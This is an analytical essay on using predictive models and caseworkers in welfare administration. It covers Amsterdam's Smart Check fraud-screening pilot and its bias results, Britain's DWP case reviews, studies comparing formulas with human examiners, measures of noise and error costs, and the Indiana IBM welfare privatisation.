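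From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications. It was meant to flag fewer people than caseworkers had, but it flagged more, and the applications it flagged were hardly any more likely to have something wrong with them. The bias also returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

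Accounts of the pilot differ on whether caseworkers also screened the applications. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each one alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. If that's right, the pilot can show that the model missed its targets, but it's weaker evidence about whether caseworkers would have done better with the same applications.

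The training data probably explains the extra investigations. The past cases had been investigated because somebody was already suspicious, so more than half were labelled as worth investigating. In the ordinary process, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose that 7% is also the true rate, that applications worth investigating look the same in both sets of data, and that the rest do too. Then if a model trained on an even mixture gives an ordinary applicant a score of 0.56, the chance that the application is worth investigating is only about 9%. To find people with a 56% chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

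The city could easily have raised the threshold, but the reversed bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected if the pattern it targeted was stronger among people the city had investigated than among all applicants. Part of the reversal may also have been chance. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 15% of 800 men and 18.3% of 800 women, a rate 22% higher for women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about one time in 13. I would therefore be slow to conclude anything from the direction of the bias, but the city couldn't conclude that the model was fair either.

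In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte.

### What the critics and the officials wanted

The city had consulted its Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, from autumn 2021. The council persuaded officials to use fewer facts and leave out age, but after six months it stopped taking part. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that using an algorithm on every application was disproportionate, because only about 3% were fraudulent. Anke van der Vliet, a longstanding member, feared the system would discriminate. She and other advocates also thought the city was neglecting recipients' real problems, such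 as rising living costs, constant paperwork and officials who distrusted them.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, doubted that engineers could build fairness into a model. Reweighting might help migrants on average but leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and the city would struggle to notice. He also questioned whether a government should use past data to judge future behaviour that it "fundamentally" cannot predict. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

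The officials also had a serious argument for the model. Bodaar said that when an investigation found nothing, the city had "wrongly harassed people". Until 2007 the city had visited every applicant at home, and a model that narrowed the search further would have spared more applicants an investigation. The officials had disclosed how the model worked, tested it before relying on it, and kept people in charge of the final decision. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve it.

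They could also point out that ending the pilot didn't end discrimination. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, noted that the city had in effect decided to go back to caseworkers its own analysis had found biased. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than officials, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, then postponed it several times. Even van der Vliet agreed that the existing system discriminated.

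I think bias among caseworkers justifies more research into alternatives, but it's a weak reason to put Smart Check into use, because the model wasn't clearly better than caseworkers in the pilot.

### If the pilot had worked

Some of the objections would have been much weaker if the pilot had gone as the officials hoped, with fewer investigations, more mistakes found and an equal false positive share for every group the city tested.

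The council's argument about proportionality is one of these. Caseworkers already look for irregularities in every application, so the 3% figure counts against their checks as well, and a model that sent fewer people to investigators would have been more proportionate. The council could still object to a computer profiling every applicant, but it would have to explain why that is worse than an official doing it. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients with their cases, argued that officials could "hide themselves behind digital walls" and that applicants would find mistakes harder to correct. The city could have eased some of that worry by giving applicants the reasons for their scores and a quick way to dispute them.

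De Zwart's worry about smaller groups would have remained, because the groups would have been too small to test. Five yes-or-no characteristics divide people into 32 groups, so 1,600 applications would give an average of 50 per group. If the model wrongly flagged 15%, that would be seven or eight people per group, far too few to tell bias from chance. This is a performance objection, since a better model would resolve it, but the city would have had no way to know that it had the better model.

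His point about future behaviour applies less well to Smart Check, because any mistake is already in the application. He could instead appeal to individual justice and object to judging someone by what was found in other people's applications, and no test result would answer that objection.

A successful model might have saved enough to pay for a search for people missing out on welfare, but the city would still have chosen to look for overpayments first. Officials told city council members about the pilot only in the month it was due to start, after years of development, and didn't ask them to vote on it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, objected to this. She thought that questions like "What is bias?" belonged to politics. The choice of the false positive share supports her view, because officials made it among themselves and it determined who would bear the risk of a needless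 investigation.

### Is the algorithm the right thing to test?

Narayanan (2025) goes further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* He is a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on fairness in machine learning and Wang and colleagues' critique of predictive optimization. He argues that fairness belongs to the whole system that makes a decision, which includes the officials, the rules, the appeals and the people affected as well as the algorithm. Asking whether the algorithm's error rates are fair is therefore a category error, and we learn little from the answer about what happens to people.

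His best evidence comes from Kentucky, where white defendants benefited more than Black defendants after judges started to use risk scores in bail decisions. A bias test of the score would not have detected the cause, which was how judges responded to the score. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Within any one county, white and Black defendants saw similar increases in release.

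Narayanan also thinks that bias tests draw attention away from other harms. If COMPAS, the criminal risk tool, had shown no racial disparity, people could still ask whether a state should lock someone up for a crime it expects them to commit. Companies that sell recruitment software advertise that it has passed a bias audit but offer little evidence that it can pick good workers. And when governments have used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud, he argues, the main failure has often been that the accused had no proper way to appeal. He suspects that campaigners have had more success with disparities than with appeals partly because appeals need paid staff.

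He wants researchers to ask how to design "algorithmic bureaucracies". That would mean stating a system's goals openly and settling disputes about them through politics. It would also mean measuring things developers tend to ignore, such as the cost of human oversight, or whether an agency would do more good by helping more people than by improving its predictions.

For Smart Check, this suggests asking what happened after a flag. A flag that leads to a polite phone call about a missing payslip does much less harm than one that leads to an unannounced home visit. The city could have changed what its investigators did and so reduced the harm of every wrong flag, for men and women and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, without changing any of the four measures.

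But "category error" seems too strong to me. Amsterdam's bias test had a fairly large effect on the world, because it led the city's elected government to stop using the model. Flagged people were also one step from an investigation, so unequal flags were likely to lead to unequal treatment, even with an official checking them first. The city used the same measures on its caseworkers, and officials could extend them to the whole process by counting who is investigated without cause, whether a caseworker or the model chose them. That would be the wider kind of study Narayanan asks for, done with the statistics he is wary of.

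He concedes that the measures are useful as diagnostics, and gives examples of organisations that changed or dropped a tool after someone found a disparity, including Amazon, which abandoned its CV screener. But he rejects treating an equal score on some measure as the goal. Amsterdam came close to doing that with its reweighting, then learned from the pilot that the equal score had guaranteed little.

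### Britain's model for choosing which claims to review

The British government is now testing a model for a similar purpose. Under its Targeted Case Review programme, officials check whether existing Universal Credit claims are correct. DWP insists that these reviews are not fraud investigations and, like Amsterdam, presents them as a way to keep people out of debt. Millions of claimants will go through a review in the coming years, according to *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026).

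Officials could aim the reviews better. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, so about four in five people reviewed had nothing wrong in their claim. DWP had assumed that around 30% would be incorrect, according to the charity CPAG's *DWP’s Targeted Case Review*. The programme has still saved an estimated £581 million over three years, slightly more than DWP expected.

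When IBTimes UK reported on the test on 19 November 2026, researchers were already warning that it might disadvantage some claimants. The department's denial to Parliament a month earlier doesn't rule out such a model, because DWP doesn't count a review as a fraud investigation. The department was answering Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, who had asked how many claims its models had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the figures differed by protected characteristic. The reply recorded by UK Parliament gave none of these figures, so nobody outside the department can draw up even the simplest row of the table above for British claimants.

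Amsterdam let journalists examine several versions of its model and ran their tests on its own data. British departments have been much less open. In February 2026 the government's public register of algorithms had only 11 records that mentioned fraud, and officials admitted the register was incomplete, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs*. The financial case for DWP's model is also modest. DWP told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that its Advances model, the only one it had in use by late 2025, had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 refused requests, though it thought its wider controls had prevented much more fraud.

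DWP could easily repeat Amsterdam's mistake with the training data. CPAG explains that DWP already uses automation and data matching to pick claims for review, so a model trained only on those reviews would learn from claims that had already looked suspicious. Reviewing a random sample of claims as well would show how common mistakes are and how many the model misses. To test for bias by race, sex or disability, DWP would also need more claimants to answer its equality questions than did for the Advances model.

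## Comparing the model with caseworkers, and with hiring more of them

Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers although, according to Lighthouse Reports, its pilot gave the city no direct way to compare them with the model. Researchers in other fields have compared human judgement with models many times, and the results mostly favour the models.

### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of turning information about a person into a prediction. In clinical prediction an expert judges the information, while in statistical (or mechanical) prediction a formula combines it. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the expert.

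By the 1990s there were many more studies. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl counted 136 and concluded that the formula was almost always as good as the expert or better. In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. They found that the formula was about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Since experts rarely beat the formula, the two must have been about equally accurate in most of the other studies.

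These studies cover human health and behaviour in general, so a council can't assume it would see the same 10% on housing claims. They also compare ways of combining information, which is only part of a caseworker's job. Grove and Meehl include an interviewer's ratings among the facts a formula can use. A caseworker might be very good at getting an embarrassed man to admit that he sleeps in a chair because he can't manage the stairs, and still be worse than a formula at deciding how much that should count. The research supports using a formula for that last step, but it doesn't show that a council could drop the interview.

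Some evidence comes from benefits too. NBER's *Errors in the Social Security Disability Award Process* (2011) describes a study of American disability insurance by Hugo Benitez-Silva, Moshe Buchinsky and John Rust. They compared official decisions on people who had applied between 1992 and 1996 with the applicants' answers to a separate survey about whether their health prevented them from working at all. By that standard, 58% of the people refused were disabled and 22% of the people paid were not. The economists then designed a formula to make the first decision from data on health and everyday functioning. They estimated that at that stage it would refuse 53% of disabled applicants, compared with 67% for officials, and pay 18% of non-disabled applicants, compared with 29% for officials.

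The formula had an advantage, though, because the economists built it to predict survey answers and judged it by survey answers, while the officials were applying a legal test. The economists looked for signs that people exaggerate in surveys, and found that 18% of those receiving the benefit said they could work, which people wouldn't say to protect their payments. They also warned that applicants might learn to describe their health in whatever way would qualify them under the formula.

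The model had a smaller advantage in a German study. *Predicting Re-Employment* (van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2023) compared three predictions of whether each of 1,158 newly unemployed people would find a job within about six months. The caseworker made one, usually after a first meeting of about 50 minutes, and the jobseeker made another. The third came from a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) trained on the previous year's records. The model was right 64.7% of the time, the jobseekers 63.0% and the caseworkers 59.7%. In a sample of this size, the differences were too small to rule out chance. Predicting that everyone would find work would have been right just over 53% of the time.

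The three predictions were based partly on different information. R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that a prediction accounts for, from 0 to 1. The model alone had an R² of 0.084. Adding the jobseekers' own predictions raised it to 0.130, and adding the caseworkers' as well raised it only to 0.140. An agency that wanted better forecasts would therefore do well to ask claimants for their own predictions, which is cheap but which few agencies do routinely.

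### Noise

The case for a model rests on consistency as well as accuracy. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation between judgements that should be the same. If two officials would decide the same claim differently, the claimant's result depends on which of them handles it.

Noise is different from bias, which is error in a consistent direction. Suppose a disabled man needs 12 hours of help a week, and one assessor would give him 8 hours and another 16. Their average is right, so they have no bias as a group, but whichever of them he gets will be four hours out. A model that always gives people like him 14 hours has a bias of two hours and no noise. The average squared error equals bias² + noise², which is 0 + 16 for the assessors and 4 + 0 for the model, so the model is more accurate despite its bias. Sunstein summed up the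 case for algorithms in the title of a 2022 article in the Duke Law Journal, "Governing by Algorithm? No Noise and (Potentially) Less Bias". The word "potentially" is needed because a model that always gave the man 18 hours would also have no noise, but its average squared error would be 36.

Noise is hard to measure from ordinary statistics. NBER reports that approval rates for disability claims in 2000 ranged from 31% in Texas to 65% in New Hampshire, but New Hampshire's applicants may have been sicker. Measuring noise properly requires comparing officials who get similar claims.

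*Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2013) uses records of more than two million applications for Social Security Disability Insurance. About 8,700 examiners decided these claims in 2005 and 2006, all following the same five-step procedure. In most offices, software assigned each new claim to the next available examiner, with a few exceptions such as terminal illness. Strict and lenient examiners therefore saw a similar mix of applicants, so differences in their approval rates came mainly from the examiners themselves.

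They estimated that for 23% of applicants, the first examiner determined whether they ever received the benefit, even after any appeals. That figure counts everyone who would succeed with a lenient enough examiner and fail with a strict enough one, so swapping any two examiners wouldn't necessarily change 23% of results. The gap between ordinary examiners was smaller but still large. According to ThinkAdvisor's *RAND analyst some SSDI examiners are easy graders* (2012), Maestas told a congressional hearing that approval rates had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points after adjusting for things like age and type of illness. Examiners approved about a third of claims at the first stage, so a fairly lenient examiner might approve 39% and a fairly strict one 27%.

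The people in the 23% were disproportionately young, low-paid or applying because of a mental health condition. The study mainly measured how much the benefit reduced work, but its results also suggest that examiners disagreed most when it was hard to tell whether someone qualified under the law. Two years later, the share of these people in work would have been 28 percentage points higher if they had never received the benefit, but the difference ranged from around 50 points for those with the mildest impairments to zero for those with the most severe.

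Evaluating disability by written rules can reduce variation between assessors but not eliminate it. Garcia-Gomez (2023), in *Selective exercise of discretion in disability insurance awards*, found that lower-paid applicants gained on average from assessors' discretion but also ran more risk of getting an unsympathetic assessor.

A model would eliminate this inconsistency, since two identical files would always get the same answer. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the answer is a good one. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan draw on the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman to distinguish inconsistent decisions from decisions made for no good reason. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes is consistent but still arbitrary. If the disability model's cutoff were badly placed, it would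 be badly placed for all 23%, and a claimant who applied again would face the same cutoff.

### The alternative to the model

An agency that rejects a model still has to decide claims somehow. Coglianese and Lai (2022) base their argument in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* on this. They call an agency's existing process a "human algorithm", meaning a series of steps that leads to a result. They think officials should ask whether a digital algorithm would work better than the human one, not whether it is perfect.

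*Digital Versus Human Algorithms*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, describes the defects of human decision-making. People forget things, get tired, look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and can hold only a handful of facts in mind at once. In groups, they can also go along with a bad plan. The essay's examples include the Bay of Pigs and the Challenger explosion, which may not reveal much about a benefits office. It also discusses speed. In early 2022 the American tax agency had a backlog of as many as 35 million returns and was trying to hire up to 10,000 people to work through the paper.

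Coglianese and Lai want officials to decide case by case whether to automate, and to do it only where they can state the goal precisely and have relevant, up-to-date data. Officials should also check that the model improves on what they do now, and plan for accountability and public involvement. A check on whether someone's income is above a limit meets the requirement for a precise goal, but a council that couldn't say whether choir practice counts as a need would not meet it.

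Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that in high-stakes decisions a model usually replaces a bureaucracy, not one person's mind. So they reject the argument that, since people are black boxes too, nobody should worry if a model is hard to understand. Bureaucracies developed rules, divided responsibilities and rights of challenge because individual officials are unreliable. That is also why the law makes officials give reasons, even though nobody supposes that those reasons describe exactly what went on in the official's head. The faults of human judgement are therefore an argument for such safeguards, and a model that removes the safeguards could leave claimants worse off even if it outperforms the average caseworker.

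The two sides may be closer than they sound, because Coglianese and Lai count legal and administrative procedures among their human algorithms. Among American disability applicants who were refused and took their case to a judge, about three-quarters eventually got the benefit, according to Maestas and colleagues. The study that NBER describes found that judges reduced the chance of refusing a disabled person by ten percentage points without paying any more people who weren't disabled. Comparing a model with the first examiner alone, without these appeals, would make the human system look worse than it was.

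But the safeguards were slow and incomplete. Claimants who reached a judge waited an average of 811 days for a decision, and more than a third of those refused didn't appeal to a judge. The 23% is what remained after the appeals. An agency could also let claimants appeal a model's decisions to the same judges, so the useful comparison is between a model with appeals and caseworkers with appeals, including how long each takes.

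### Making the comparison fair

A fair comparison requires the model and the caseworkers to decide the same claims. Since 2007 the US Social Security Administration has used a predictive model to pick out disability claims that are very likely to succeed and easy to document. The claims left for ordinary handling are harder, so even good examiners will make more mistakes on them. An agency can make the comparison fair by drawing a random sample of all claims and having the model and the caseworkers decide each one without access to the other's answer.

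The agency then needs to know who was right. If it counts a decision as correct when it matches the caseworker's, the caseworker gets a perfect score and the model can at best equal it. The American formula had the opposite advantage. A better standard would be a thorough examination by experienced officials who don't know what the model or the caseworker decided. At least two of them should examine each claim, because if they often disagree, a small difference between the model and the caseworkers doesn't mean much.

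An agency may later discover that it paid someone who didn't qualify, but it usually learns nothing more about the people it refused. Its records therefore include many wrongful payments and very few wrongful refusals. A model trained and tested on those records can do very well in tests while turning away people who qualify.

Differences between caseworkers can fill some of the gap. Suppose Anna and Ben each get 100 similar claims. Anna pays 50 and Ben pays 70, and audits later show which payments were wrong. The agency uses the model to pick 20 of Ben's 70 paid claims to refuse, then compares the wrongful payments among the remaining 50 with those among Anna's 50. If the remaining 50 include fewer, the model was better than Anna at choosing whom to refuse. Researchers have used this method to compare models with American judges in bail cases. It provides no information about people whom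 even Ben refused, so the agency also has to re-examine a random sample of refusals.

Checking forecasts requires another precaution, because helping people at risk can make their risk look lower than it was, as with the single parents on the training course. A caseworker's forecast of a bad outcome may look wrong only because he acted to prevent it.

Finally, the agency has to weigh different errors. Suppose caseworkers decide 1,000 housing claims, wrongly refuse 40 and wrongly pay 110. A model deciding the same claims wrongly refuses 60 and wrongly pays 50. The model makes 110 errors and the caseworkers make 150, so in a press release the model wins. But a family that can't pay its rent may lose its home, while the council can often recover a wrongful payment. If a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm, the totals are:

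caseworkers: 5 × 40 + 110 = 310

model: 5 × 60 + 50 = 350

The model makes about a quarter fewer errors, but with these numbers it does more harm whenever a wrongful refusal is more than three times as bad as a wrongful payment. No dataset contains the right ratio, and it isn't obvious, since wrongful payments can leave claimants in debt.

The council doesn't have to reject the model because of this. It could change the threshold so that the model refused fewer people. If the model then wrongly refused 35 people and wrongly paid 100, it would beat the caseworkers on both kinds of error, whatever ratio the council used to weigh them. The original objection was about performance, and the council could answer it in an afternoon, but only if someone had counted the two kinds of error separately.

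The German forecasts show the same pattern. The model predicted that about 67% of the jobseekers would find work, while the caseworkers predicted 53%, which was close to the actual share. Together with the accuracy figures, this implies that the model wrongly predicted that about 245 of every 1,000 jobseekers would find work, compared with about 200 for the caseworkers. These jobseekers would miss out if the agency helped only those it expected to struggle. If overlooking one of them is more than about twice as bad as offering help to someone who doesn't need it, the caseworkers did better, despite being less accurate. Again, a different threshold might have changed that result.

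### Spending the money on staff

An agency with money for a better model could hire more caseworkers instead. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, offer a way to compare the two options. They imagine an agency that wants to find and help the worst-off people in a population, such as those who will be unemployed longest. The agency can't interview everyone, so a model ranks people and caseworkers interview those at the top of the list.

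Three quantities matter. β is the share of people who are in the worst-off group, α is the share that caseworkers have time to interview, and R² measures how good the model's predictions are. V is the share of the worst-off group that the agency actually interviews. The prediction-access ratio, or PAR, compares what the agency gains from a small increase Δ in α with what it gains from an equal increase in R²:

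PAR = [V(α + Δ, β, R²) − V(α, β, R²)] / [V(α, β, R² + Δ) − V(α, β, R²)]

If the PAR is above 1, the agency finds more people by adding interviews than by raising R² by the same amount, and if it is below 1, the reverse is true. A one-point rise in R² may cost much more or much less than interviewing another 1% of people, so the agency also has to compare costs. It should hire more caseworkers if the cost of the extra interviews, divided by the cost of the better model, is less than the PAR.

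Suppose an agency has 10,000 jobseekers, 1,500 of whom will be out of work for over a year, and it can interview 1,500 people. Its model has an R² of 0.15. If outcomes and the model's errors both follow bell curves, as they do in the simplest version of the theory, the agency will find about 480 of the 1,500. Another 100 interviews would find about 25 more, while raising R² to 0.16 would find about 10 more, so the PAR is about 2.4. If the interviews cost €50,000 and the better model €30,000, the cost ratio is 1.7. This is below the PAR, so the agency should hire. It would pay €2,000 for each extra person found through interviews, compared with €3,000 through the better model.

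Now suppose the same agency has no model and picks people at random. Another 100 interviews would help it find 15 more of the people it is looking for, while a very weak model, with an R² of 0.01, would help it find about 57 more. The PAR is about 0.26, so the agency should get a model unless the extra interviews cost about a quarter as much as the model or less.

Fischer-Abaigar and his co-authors call prediction a "first and last-mile effort" for this reason. It is most valuable when an agency can barely predict at all, and again when its predictions are nearly perfect and it has just enough capacity to see everyone in need. For cases between these extremes, they proved that the PAR for small changes is at least 1 if R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the worst-off group is between 3% and 50% of the population, and the agency can't interview more people than are in that group. The PAR becomes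 very large when the agency can interview only a tiny share of the group.

They then tested the idea on administrative records of 274,515 German jobseekers. They trained a model on spells of unemployment that began in 2010 and 2011 and tested it on spells from 2015. The model had an R² of 0.15, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. About 15% of spells lasted over a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. If the agency had interviewed the 10% of jobseekers whom the model ranked as most at risk, it would have found 28% of the long-term unemployed. Interviewing 25% would have raised that to 56%, and finding three-quarters would have required interviewing roughly 40%. Interviewing another 10% of jobseekers generally found more of the long-term unemployed than raising R² from 0.15 to 0.25, which would be hard to achieve.

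A decision tree at most four questions deep did nearly as well as the full model, reducing the share of high-risk people found by 1% to 8%. It fits on one sheet of paper, and a caseworker could explain it to a claimant. An agency might reasonably choose the tree and make up the difference with a few more interviews.

This is good evidence against assuming that improving a model further is the best use of money, but it's weaker evidence for hiring. The researchers simulated extra capacity rather than observing an agency that hired staff. They counted an interview as a success if it reached someone in the worst-off group, even if the caseworker missed the problem or had no useful help to offer. Given how much American examiners disagreed, this probably overstates how much new caseworkers would help. An agency also has to pay salaries every year, while it may pay most of the cost of a model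 once.

The calculation also assumes that wrongly selecting someone does no harm. That is roughly true of an invitation to discuss job training, but not of a fraud investigation. If Amsterdam had hired more investigators and changed nothing else, it would have found more mistakes but also visited more people who had made none. For investigations, V would have to include a deduction for each of those visits, which would weaken the case for more capacity.

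A sequel, *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious about general answers. It lets an agency use its own data to compare any of its options, including larger payments or collecting more information, and says that the best investment depends on where the agency starts. It cites mixed evidence on the value of targeting individuals. Early-warning systems in Wisconsin schools could deliver much of their benefit without predicting anything about individual pupils, but for preventing evictions, choosing individual households worked much better than choosing neighbourhoods.

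*Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) examines eviction prevention. An earlier mathematical model had suggested that targeting individuals beats simpler methods only when inequality is low and the budget is high. But the model assumed that an agency knows who is best off and can exclude them even without targeting individuals. Canvassers who knock on every door in an area don't have that information. In data from St. Louis, sending them to the addresses with the highest predicted risk reached more households in danger of eviction than canvassing whole areas, even though the city is highly segregated.

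### Checking the borderline claims

An agency can also spend money on both the model and caseworkers, and use caseworkers where the model helps least. In *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation*, Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2026) start with a perfect score, which gives each person's true chance of being in need. Even this score picks some of the wrong people, and only checking individuals can identify them.

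Cortes-Gomez and colleagues proved that an agency that can afford only a limited number of checks should check people whose scores are near the point where the money would otherwise run out. It should pay people with higher scores straight away and not check those with lower scores.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 300 grants, and their true chances of being in need are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Paying the 300 people with the highest scores would reach 255 people in need and waste 45 grants. Now suppose caseworkers can also check 200 people. If they check the top 200, the grants reach 269 people in need. If the agency instead pays everyone above 85% without a check and has the caseworkers check everyone between 65% and 85%, the grants reach 289, because checks at the top mostly confirm what the agency already expected.

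Checking helps more when many scores fall in the uncertain middle than when most are near 0 or 100%. The researchers also worked out how to split one budget between checks and grants, and found that the right cutoff depends only on the cost of a check relative to a grant. They tested the method on income-based social programmes and on landmine clearance in Colombia, where it did substantially better than using scores alone. The method assumes that a check always reveals the truth, which is more plausible when verifying income from a payslip than when assessing back pain.

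It also suits a benefit that the agency has to ration. In the example, 500 of the 1,000 applicants are in need, and at least 200 of them will go without whatever the agency does. The 211 who miss out all have scores below 65%, and the agency refuses them without anyone looking at their claims. If the law promised the grant to everyone in need, the agency would have to check all 650 applicants with low scores to find those 211 people. Because the score is already perfect, it would have to hire people to do the checking.

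## What caseworker discretion contributes

An agency that uses caseworkers only to check borderline scores is using them to measure need more accurately. Defenders of discretion think caseworkers do other useful things, such as bending a rule that gives the wrong result or refusing to carry out a cruel policy. Some of these require a person who can change the decision, but others only require a person the claimant can talk to, which an agency could provide even if a model made the decision.

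### Correcting a rule in a case nobody foresaw

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argued that every general law will sometimes give a bad result, even if the lawmaker did nothing wrong, because human affairs are too varied for one rule to fit every case. When the law handles a case badly, Aristotle said, a judge should decide it as the lawmaker would have if he had known about it. He called this equity, and compared it to the lead rulers that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone.

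In 2016 Arkansas began using software to set the hours of home care for disabled people on Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. An assessor filled in a long questionnaire during a visit, and a formula turned the answers into hours. One amputee was recorded as having no foot problems, which was true but presumably made the person look less in need of help. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that applying a rule strictly can defeat the rule's purpose. An assessor with discretion over the hours could have considered the purpose of the question about feet and allowed for the amputation.

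When a claim form misses a relevant circumstance, a council can add a box for it or let a caseworker judge each case. "Rules versus Standards" (1992), by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, explains when the extra box is worth adding. A rule, such as a savings limit of £16,000, settles what the law requires before a case arises, while a standard, such as "reasonable help", leaves an official to settle it afterwards. Rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so the choice depends partly on how often a situation comes up. Suppose a council would spend £5,000 researching and writing a rule about claimants who share a kitchen with a lodger, or £50 each time an official considered such a claim. The rule would save £45,000 over 1,000 claims but waste £4,500 if only ten arrived.

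By this reasoning, Arkansas should have added the box, since amputations aren't rare among people who need care at home. The objection to its form is therefore about how well it performed. But Aristotle would expect the new form to miss some other case, and Kaplow's calculations suggest that writing a rule for every unusual case isn't worthwhile. Anastasopoulos, in *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, similarly argues that software that relies on statistical regularities can mishandle unusual cases, so he would prefer AI to support officials rather than replace them.

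Officials also make exceptions when the rule is right. Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer in 100 of 10,000 claims. Officials correct 80 of these errors, but they also wrongly make an exception in 2% of the other 9,900 claims, which adds 198 new errors. If all errors are equally serious, discretion does more good than harm only when officials wrongly override the rule in fewer than about 0.8% of the claims it gets right.

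Equity therefore needs someone who is good at recognising exceptions and has the power to make them, but this needn't be the caseworker who handles the claim. The Arkansas assessor could have referred the case to a specialist. An appeal tribunal could also correct the decision, but only if the claimant realised that something had gone wrong and could cope without the care while waiting.

### Finding out what the form doesn't ask

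In *When the State Meets the Street*, Zacka (2017) draws on eight months as a receptionist at an antipoverty agency in an American city he calls Norville, where people came for help with food stamps, housing and winter fuel. He thinks frontline staff have to translate each person's story into a case that fits the agency's categories, which often takes some forcing. Staff who hear the story can also notice what the categories leave out.

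Suppose a woman applies for help with heating, and her last bill was very low. On a form this looks like low need. A caseworker asks why, and the woman explains that her boiler broke in November and she has been sleeping in her coat. She hadn't mentioned it because the form only had a space for what she had paid.

Caseworkers may not find out much this way, since in the German study of jobseekers, caseworkers' forecasts added very little to those of the model and the jobseekers themselves. Predicting whether someone will find a job is different from noticing a broken boiler, so the study isn't conclusive. But it suggests that an agency should first try asking claimants better questions, including an open one about anything the form doesn't cover.

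Open-ended questions also give caseworkers more chances to pry. A caseworker who can ask about anything can ask who else has been sleeping in the house, and the claimant may not feel able to refuse to answer.

A caseworker can interview a claimant without deciding the claim. When American cities used the VI-SPDAT to rank homeless people, a caseworker could ask the questions and leave the ranking to the score. But what the caseworker learns has to reach someone who can act on it. If what the woman said about the boiler goes into a box marked "other comments" that the model ignores and no official reads, it can't affect the decision.

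### Helping people to claim

Some of the best evidence about what caseworkers do comes from Indiana, where the state largely replaced local caseworkers with call centres and online forms. The case is evidence about losing caseworkers' help, not about letting a score decide claims, because Indiana used no model to predict anyone's need or honesty and state officials still made the final decisions on eligibility.

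In 2006 the state gave a group of companies led by IBM a ten-year contract worth over a billion dollars. It covered food stamps (SNAP), cash assistance for poor families with children (TANF) and Medicaid. Until then, a local caseworker had looked after each family's case and guided them through the application in person. Under the new system, as The Nation describes it, people applied online, faxed in their documents and had an interview with a private call-centre worker. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to the call centres, where they worked through a computerised queue of tasks, and someone who rang twice would speak to two different people.

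Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, used the way the system spread to measure its effects. It reached 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May. It worked so badly that the state halted the expansion in January 2009, leaving 33 of its 92 counties with their caseworkers. Looking only at the counties that changed would be misleading, because the recession was pushing up benefit claims. Wu and Meyer therefore compared the change in those counties with the change in the others, an approach known as difference-in-differences. In simplified form:

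effect = (after ÷ before in IBM counties) ÷ (after ÷ before in other counties) − 1

If enrolment went from 100 to 102 in the IBM counties and from 100 to 120 in the others, the effect would be 1.02 ÷ 1.20 − 1, or −15%, even though enrolment rose in both. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have followed the same path without IBM. Nobody can prove that, but their SNAP enrolment had moved closely together for 18 years. Wu and Meyer left out the state's two most populous counties, which weren't much like the rest.

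A year after the change, enrolment was lower than it would otherwise have been, by 15% in SNAP, 24% in TANF and 4% in Medicaid. The effect seems to have differed mainly because some programmes made people prove more often that they still qualified. TANF families had to do this every six months, while most people on Medicaid had to do it once a year. TANF families were also poorer, so they might have coped less well with the new system. To check this, Wu and Meyer looked at people who were receiving all three benefits before the change. Over the next three years, enrolment among these people fell by an average of 11.5% in TANF and 4.2% in SNAP, and hardly at all in Medicaid.

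Claimants could lose their benefits at renewal over a single missing document, and refusal notices didn't explain what was wrong with the form. According to the state's later lawsuit against IBM, one woman missed a renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. She rang the call centre to explain, but still lost her Medicaid and then her food stamps.

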